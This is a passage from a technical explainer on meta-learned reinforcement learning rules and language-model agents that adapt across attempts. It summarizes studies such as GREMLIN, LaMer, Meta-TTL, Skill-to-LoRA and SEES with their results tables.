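The state drifts slowly if α is 1/16 and jumps if α is 1. A second random network, the anchor, assigns one preferred action to each state, and a third gives each new state a score f between −1 and 1. The reward is ½f, with ½ subtracted if the agent did not choose the preferred action. All of these networks are untrained, so a game is defined by a set of random numbers.

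Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN twice learned to beat both the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. The training set was 16 of the first 48 games that passed. It contained the eight games in which the learner had the largest advantage, four in which the learner also beat the anchor, and four chosen at random from the rest.

GREMLIN's outer loop followed DiscoRL's procedure, starting from a random rule and running 32 agents in parallel. It used 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best rule, 150 times as many, though its agents had to learn from images, unlike GREMLIN's.

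Gaspard then fixed the rule and trained fresh agents for 4 million steps on 26 games: the 16 training games, four generated games not used in training and six games designed by people. GREMLIN's agents had a higher average score than agents trained with the initial random rule on every game. For the generated games, Gaspard scaled scores so that random play was 0 and DQN was 1. GREMLIN scored 0.97 on the eight training games with the largest advantage, 0.98 on the four in which the learner beat the anchor, 0.88 on the four chosen at random and 0.96 on the four not used in training.

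The shared part therefore works on new games of the same kind, even with only 16 training games. This agrees with the argument that its inputs give it little opportunity to memorize individual games. The human-designed games are a harder test. The table gives scores averaged over five agents, and higher is better.

| Game | Initial rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
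| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scores higher than the initial rule on all six games, but lower than DQN on all six and lower than Disco103 on five. Disco103's training set included the four Atari games but not Acrobot or LunarLander. Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and trained for much less time than DeepMind's, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Disco103 performs at its best.

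In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses a point for each step it takes, up to 500. The initial rule almost never succeeds. GREMLIN's agents also failed after 500,000 training steps, averaging −499, but four of the five learned to reach the target by 4 million. If the fifth scored about −500, the other four averaged about −159, still well below DQN's score.

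Acrobot also requires an agent to learn from the delayed effects of its actions, which the generated games may not. A rule that reinforces rewarded actions, like π̂ = ηr in the one-decision game, can do well when every step gives useful feedback, and GREMLIN's games reward agreement with the anchor at each step. In Acrobot, every step before the target brings the same penalty, so the immediate reward doesn't distinguish actions that build the momentum needed to reach the target from those that don't.

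Gaspard offers several explanations for the remaining gap and cannot choose between them. The generated games may be too similar and have too few long delays, or the outer loop may have been too short. The rule may also learn slowly or unstably. Even a good rule can do badly if the agent's learning rate is unsuitable or its network too small. The screening used a relative of DQN, so the training games probably favour DQN as a competitor.

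Gaspard did only one discovery run and didn't test the design without the anchor, the screening or the slow drift, so the source of the improvement is also unknown. Gaspard proposes discovery runs on unscreened neural games and on simple hand-written tasks, using the same amount of compute for each. Gaspard also proposes comparing a fixed set of games with a steady supply of new ones, which would directly measure how much environment diversity matters here. The scores on unused games suggest that more games from the same generator would help less than games with longer delays and rarer rewards.

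### Other ways to find a rule

Update rules can also be improved without meta-gradients. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods, in the training environments and in others.

Evolution strategies add random changes to the rule's weights, train agents with each changed version, and move the weights towards the versions whose agents scored best. In the one-decision game, trying η = 1 and η = −1 gives expected rewards of 0.562 and 0.438. Half the difference, 0.062, is close to the exact slope of 0.0625. Evolution strategies don't require differentiating through the agent's updates, so a rule can be evaluated over an agent's whole lifetime, but they need a lot of simulated play.

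Goldie and colleagues also distilled finished rules into second networks and used symbolic distillation, which searches for a formula that imitates the rule. They also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code. The model started from a hand-designed algorithm and was given each proposal's score. They applied these methods to LPG and to rules that replace smaller parts of the training process. They trained most rules on either a single simulated robot called Ant or four MinAtar games. The test environments included other robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game.

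The best method depended on the number of inputs. When the learned rule replaced the part of PPO that limits each update, the language model's versions did worst on the training environments and best outside them. They stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks. For a simple optimizer with eight inputs, the language model's versions did best both on the training environments and outside them.

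In an optimizer without memory that took about 20 inputs, the language model and the symbolic formulas failed badly, and only neural networks could use the extra information. In a version with memory, the neural rule overfitted its training games. The language model did better outside them with a rule very similar to Adam, the hand-designed optimizer it had started from.

Distilling LPG into another network raised the average score on MinAtar without further play. Distilling it into a network half as wide also raised the score, perhaps because the smaller network could not copy the peculiarities that LPG had learned from its training grids. LPG has about 200,000 weights, while the optimizer with 20 inputs has about 1,000, so LPG could overfit more easily. Symbolic formulas rarely transferred better than the networks they imitated, contrary to an earlier suggestion that simple formulas should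 generalize.

The language model had an advantage outside the training environments, but its optimizers used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned separately for the starting algorithm in each environment, including the test ones. A neural rule without a learning rate setting did not benefit from this tuning. The language model also needs a good algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues had none for LPG, whose predictions have no predefined meaning.

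They trained each rule only once because of the compute required, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, LPG improved when distilled into a network of the same size, but the confidence intervals overlap.

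## Language model agents that learn across episodes

An agent trained with a learned update rule starts from random weights and learns everything about a game by playing it. A language model agent, by contrast, is pretrained on text about fridges, online shops and text adventures before any outer loop runs. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the shared part, and a good score in a held-out environment may not be due to meta-learning at all.

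The inner loop usually changes the text in the model's context. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, or a second model rewrites the agent's instructions, and the next attempt starts with the new text. The weights stay fixed, as in RL² and AdA, but here the environment-specific part is text that people can read. An inner loop can also train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The outer loop changes either the model's weights or the instructions that tell it how to adapt. An environment is often a single puzzle or request, which the agent attempts several times from the same starting point.

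### Rewards summed across attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so an agent gets no credit for a failed attempt that reveals something useful. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that does give this credit. The agent has up to three attempts at a task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection that describes its mistakes and a new plan. The reflection and the record of earlier attempts go into the prompt for the next attempt.

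The outer loop trains the model's weights with a reward that adds up over attempts. For an action in attempt n, it is

Gₙ = gₙ + γ·gₙ₊₁ + γ²·gₙ₊₂,

where gₙ is the reward still to come in the same attempt, the other two terms are the rewards of later attempts, and γ is a discount factor, normally 0.6. A success is worth 10, so an opening move that leads to success only on the second attempt earns about 6. The text of the reflection earns the reward of the attempt that follows it.

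Suppose a win is worth 10, and a reckless guess wins 30 per cent of the time but teaches the agent nothing, while a cautious opening never wins but lets the agent win 90 per cent of its second attempts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts only the first attempt, the guess is worth 3 and the cautious opening 0. If a second attempt also counts, with its reward discounted by γ = 0.6, guessing twice is worth 3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 3 = 4.3 and the cautious opening is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. With γ = 0.3, guessing is better again, by 3.6 to 2.7. In the experiments, the best γ was about 0.6 for two environments and 0.9 for the third.

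Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on three problems. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck. In MineSweeper, it uncovers a board without hitting hidden mines. In Webshop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. The baseline in the table is the strongest of the four ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried. Each method had the same number of attempts per weight update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another.

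| Success rate (%) | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, three attempts | 12.9 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Untrained model with reflections, three attempts | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary training, three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training with reflections, three attempts | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
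| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads ordinary training by 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On MineSweeper and Webshop, its first attempt is worse than that of ordinary training, so the agent gives up some immediate success to learn about the task. AdA did not make this trade-off.

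The agents trained in the ordinary way had never been given reflections, so Jiang and colleagues also tested them with the same memory. Their scores rose by 4 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper and fell by 1 on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points, which is the best measure of how much the outer loop gains by linking the attempts.

The agent succeeded more often with only its short reflections in memory than with only the full records of past attempts. Its success rates were 56.4 versus 34.8 per cent on Sokoban boards, 80.5 versus 69.5 per cent on MineSweeper boards, and 92.8 versus 89.3 per cent on Webshop requests. The reflections need not be well reasoned, however. In one printed in the paper, the agent recommends a MineSweeper cell because it is not next to any uncovered cell, then adds that it is next to an uncovered 2. Every attempt starts from the same state, so knowing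 the location of the mine that ended the last attempt helps even without good reasoning.

### Harder boards and new chores

In the first of two transfer tests, Jiang and colleagues made the puzzles harder. LaMer had trained on six-by-six boards with two boxes in Sokoban and three mines in MineSweeper, and the test boards had more of each. Success fell for both LaMer and ordinary training, but at the hardest setting LaMer led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. This is parametric variation, because only the number of boxes or mines changes.

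The second test changed the kind of task. It used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and chooses actions such as opening a drawer. The agent trained on four kinds of chore and was then tested on two new ones: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and putting away two objects instead of one.

| Success rate (%) | Cool an object (new) | Put away two objects (new) |
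|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| LaMer | 81.0 | 50.2 |

These chores are new combinations of familiar steps. Training included putting away a single object and heating an object, which has the same structure as cooling one but uses a different appliance. Training and test tasks differ less here than in Meta-World, where the agent goes from pushing blocks to opening a drawer. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to harder versions of the same environment and relatively similar domains. They also trained a separate agent for each of the four environments, so they did not test whether an agent that has learned to explore in MineSweeper also explores better in a shop.

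### Overfitting to the training environment

Two studies from 2026 tested this larger step, but with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of LaMer's linked attempts. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments were a web shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, ALFWorld, and BabyAI (a grid world in which the agent follows instructions).

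Transfer within an environment was strong. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on only the easy shopping tasks raised its success on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent. But there was only weak transfer between environments. The next table gives averages over the five choices of training environment.

| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
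| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

Training in BabyAI reduced the larger model's success in the web shop from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in the background knowledge each environment requires, what the agent observes and how it must phrase its actions. Training on several environments, mixed or in sequence, gave a better overall balance, and sequential training caused little forgetting.

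Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, report that scores in unseen environments fell during training while scores in the training environment rose. Xi and colleagues found small average gains instead, and the models' different starting points may explain why. Liu and colleagues first warmed up an eight-billion-parameter model, partly with expert demonstrations, until it had some success in every test environment, so its scores had further to fall.

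Liu and colleagues then asked which training environments do the least damage. Transfer was better from environments where the agent has to take in more information at each step and make longer, more contingent plans. Resemblance to the test environment was not the main factor. Training on Sokoban helped more in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, than training on ALFWorld did, although SciWorld's tasks are much like ALFWorld's. Correlations across only four environments are weak evidence, but they also tested the effect of more information by experiment, adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training. This consistently improved scores in other environments. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve those scores, though it did not improve scores in the training environment.

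The pretrained model has some ability in all of these environments, but an outer loop that trains it on only one of them can reduce its ability in the others.

### Learning how to give advice

The outer loop in *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains only a text, called the meta-prompt. The system's two language models have fixed weights, so the outer loop can't erode them. The actor, Gemini 3 Flash, attempts the task. After each attempt, the meta-agent, GPT-5, reads the record of all attempts so far and follows the meta-prompt to rewrite the actor's instructions. Those instructions are the environment-specific part of the system.

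The outer loop gives later attempts more weight. If attempt k scores Jₖ, the session's score is

Σ k·Jₖ / (J_max · Σ k),

where J_max is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1 gets 0.47, while one that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.33, although both average 0.4.

In each round of the outer loop, the system runs a session on one training task. A language model then lists the facts specific to that task, looks for faults in the meta-agent's advice, and proposes a new meta-prompt. The proposal replaces the current one if it does better on validation tasks. Lou and colleagues divide each gain by the usual spread of scores on that task, so that a few easily improved tasks don't decide the outcome. A gain of 0.05 on a task whose scores vary by 0.02 therefore counts for more (2.5) than a gain of 0.10 on a task whose scores vary by 0.20 (0.5). The process took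 12 to 15 rounds and cost 30 to 70 dollars per benchmark.

One session on Balances, a text adventure about spells that was not among the training games, illustrates the inner loop. The agent had six attempts of up to 50 commands each and scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25. It became trapped in a cave when it took coins from a pair of scales. The meta-agent first advised adding a silver coin to one side, then casting a spell on the scales, but neither worked. Because the actor had followed both pieces of advice exactly, the meta-agent dropped those ideas and worked out from the record that the silver coin should replace a bronze one. This solved the puzzle on the fifth attempt. The wrong guesses did not lower the score because each new set of instructions began with the commands that had already earned points.

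Lou and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks: Jericho, a collection of text adventures; WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites; and τ²-bench, in which the agent serves customers by chat and changes their bookings or orders. The table gives the weighted session score. The untrained advice column shows results for the same two models with a meta-prompt that the outer loop has not improved. The best rival is the strongest of six other methods that adapt between attempts.

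| Test | Actor alone | Untrained advice | Best rival | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho, the three training games | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| Jericho, three new games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| WebArena-Lite, new tasks on training sites | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| WebArena-Lite, two new sites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| τ²-bench, new airline tasks | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
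| τ²-bench, new retail tasks | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| τ²-bench, telecom (new domain) | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

Meta-TTL does best in every row, including the three with new games, sites or domains. Those environments still share a lot with the training ones. The new games accept the same kinds of typed commands, the new websites run in the same browser, and the telecom agent, like the airline agent, follows a written policy and uses tools to change a customer's records. Lou and colleagues learned a separate meta-prompt for each benchmark, so the table shows transfer from one website to another but doesn't test transfer from websites to text adventures.

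### Reading the shared part

Researchers can read a meta-prompt directly because it is in ordinary English, whereas in most of the earlier cases they had to infer what the shared part held by freezing layers or swapping inputs. The meta-prompt for Jericho contains several pages of rules and names no game, room or puzzle. One rule reads: "A command is verified only from the source state in which it succeeded." Other rules require the meta-agent to keep the best route so far, change one thing at a time, and check whether the actor followed the last advice before deciding that the advice was wrong. The meta-prompts for the other two benchmarks contain similar rules.

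Each meta-prompt also contains knowledge specific to its family of environments. The Jericho meta-prompt explains what a text adventure's error messages imply, and the τ²-bench meta-prompt lists what to check before changing a customer's record. This knowledge carries over to a new game or a new company, but the rules about error messages would be useless on a website.

Lou and colleagues compared their outer loop with GEPA, an existing method that also improves prompts by having a language model reflect on results. GEPA's meta-prompt for Jericho contains memorized facts about one game, evidently Detective, which is one of the three training games. It lists the rooms that kill the player, the route that scored 330 of 360 points and the exact command "shoot man with pistol". Lou and colleagues suggest that GEPA encourages this memorization by keeping candidate prompts that do well on individual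 tasks, whereas their method keeps a single prompt that has to do well across all the validation tasks.

GEPA's meta-prompt still improved scores on the new games, despite containing memorized facts. In this comparison, Lou and colleagues used a much smaller meta-agent, Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.168 without training, 0.198 with GEPA's meta-prompt and 0.232 with Meta-TTL's. GEPA's text also contains general advice, such as naming the exact action that led to a death, and this advice may have transferred.

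### Pretraining as a rival explanation

A held-out score can be high because the pretrained model could already do the tasks. Three baselines help separate this prior ability from the effect of the outer loop. The first is the pretrained model with no adaptation, and the second is the same model running the same inner loop without anything learned by the outer loop. The third is an agent that trains for equally long in the same environments without linking its attempts, and that has the same memory at test time.

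In Meta-TTL's results on the new Jericho games, the actor alone scores 0.228, untrained advice adds 0.058 and the learned meta-prompt adds another 0.128. On the new websites, the corresponding figures are 0.694, 0.028 and 0.044, so the pretrained actor alone accounts for about nine tenths of the final score. In the telecom domain, they are 0.272, 0.161 and 0.150. The outer loop raises the score in all three domains, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what the pretrained models can already do. If GPT-5 remembered solutions to the Jericho games from its training data, the untrained advice would benefit as well, so subtracting the score with untrained advice would remove most of that effect.

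Pretraining also limits what the outer loop can achieve. The actor scored 0.228 on the new games with no advice, but 0.168 with advice from a Qwen3-4B meta-agent before outer-loop training. Training the meta-agent's weights by reinforcement learning over 1,920 sessions raised the score only to 0.174. The learned meta-prompt brought it to 0.232, about the same as with no advice, while the same kind of outer loop with GPT-5 reached 0.414.

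The learned text can also help other models. When Lou and colleagues gave the meta-prompt from the main experiment to Qwen3-8B, which served as both actor and meta-agent, its score on the new games rose from 0.094 to 0.201. A version of MAML on the same model averaged 0.157, with scores of 0.405, 0.065 and 0 on the three games.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with all three baselines on three problems. Without further training, Qwen3-4B gains almost nothing from writing reflections, so LaMer's improvement between attempts can't come from pretraining alone. The evidence is less complete on the new ALFWorld chores. The pretrained model succeeds at cooling an object 42.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on the four other chores adds 15.3 points, and LaMer adds another 22.9, for a total of 81.0 per cent. The 22.9-point gain combines the effect of linking the attempts with the effect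 of having a memory, because ordinary training was tested with memory only in the other three environments.

Another useful control would be to run the outer loop on unrelated environments. Xi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model only in the web shop, and its success rate on ALFWorld tasks rose from 13.2 to 23.1 per cent. A web shop teaches little about kitchens, so the gain presumably comes from something more generic, such as answering in the right format or not giving up early. Some of the gain on new chores from LaMer and ordinary training could have the same source.

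### One adapter for each task or one for several

An adapter gives the inner loop or the outer loop a small set of weights to change while the pretrained model stays fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scale and B and A are narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and adapters of width 16, the original has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter about 131,000. Designers have to decide whether each environment gets its own adapter or related environments share one.

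*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) compared putting a written guide in a software agent's prompt with training an adapter from the guide. Programmers often give agents such guides to procedures like setting up automatic testing. For each guide, Zhang and Qi had a language model invent requests that call for it and answer them with the guide in view. They then trained an adapter to give those answers without the guide. On 210 tasks covering 21 such skills, the base model solved 59, the model with the full guide in its prompt solved 54, and the model with the matching adapter solved 65. The adapter's lead of 6 tasks over the base model is no larger than the sampling error of a single score.

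Zhang and Qi also trained one adapter on the pooled examples from six skills. The separate adapters did better on all six, completing 7 tasks in 10 against 3 on one skill, and 4 against 3 on another. They had chosen the adapter's width and the number of training examples by the score on the first of these two skills, which favours the separate adapter there.

They conclude that the gains are specific to each skill and do not come from general training in software work. Another of their tests suggests that both matter. The model solved 46.7 per cent of tasks with the right adapter and 35.6 per cent with the adapter for the least similar skill, which is still well above the base model. An adapter trained on one skill evidently also learned something useful for others.

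The comparison came out differently for simulated kitchen robots. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that finds the steps where long tasks most often fail and practises them by reinforcement learning. It sorts steps into eleven families, such as opening fixtures or placing objects on surfaces, and gives each family one adapter. To test this choice, *SEES* used five related pick-and-place tasks, training on three and holding out the other two, the siblings.

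| Success rate (%) | Three trained tasks | Two sibling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| One adapter per task | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| One shared adapter | 74.0 | 80.0 |

The task-specific adapters improved their own tasks and left the sibling tasks slightly worse. The shared adapter did better on both, with 40 training steps in total against 40 for each task-specific adapter. These differences are a few points from a single comparison, but a second benchmark supports the result for siblings. In each of its four groups of ten tasks, a shared adapter improved the tasks left out of training by between 1 and 11 points. The gains were much smaller on entirely new kitchen tasks with several stages, where three rounds of practice raised one robot model's success rate from 3.5 to 6.1 per cent and another's from 6.0 to 7.1.

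The two studies measure different things. Zhang and Qi tested their shared adapter only on skills it had trained on, and those skills need different files, tools and checks, so the pooled examples may compete for a small number of weights. The pick-and-place tasks need nearly the same movements, so practice on one helps with the next. In the linear problems, pooling helped only when the environments used the same few directions, and adapters seem to follow a similar pattern. In *SEES*, people grouped the tasks into families in advance, based on which ones they judged to be alike.

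A designer can also avoid the choice by splitting the parameters. DeGAML-LLM (2026) uses separate parameters for general and specific learning, so an update for one environment doesn't have to overwrite what all environments share.
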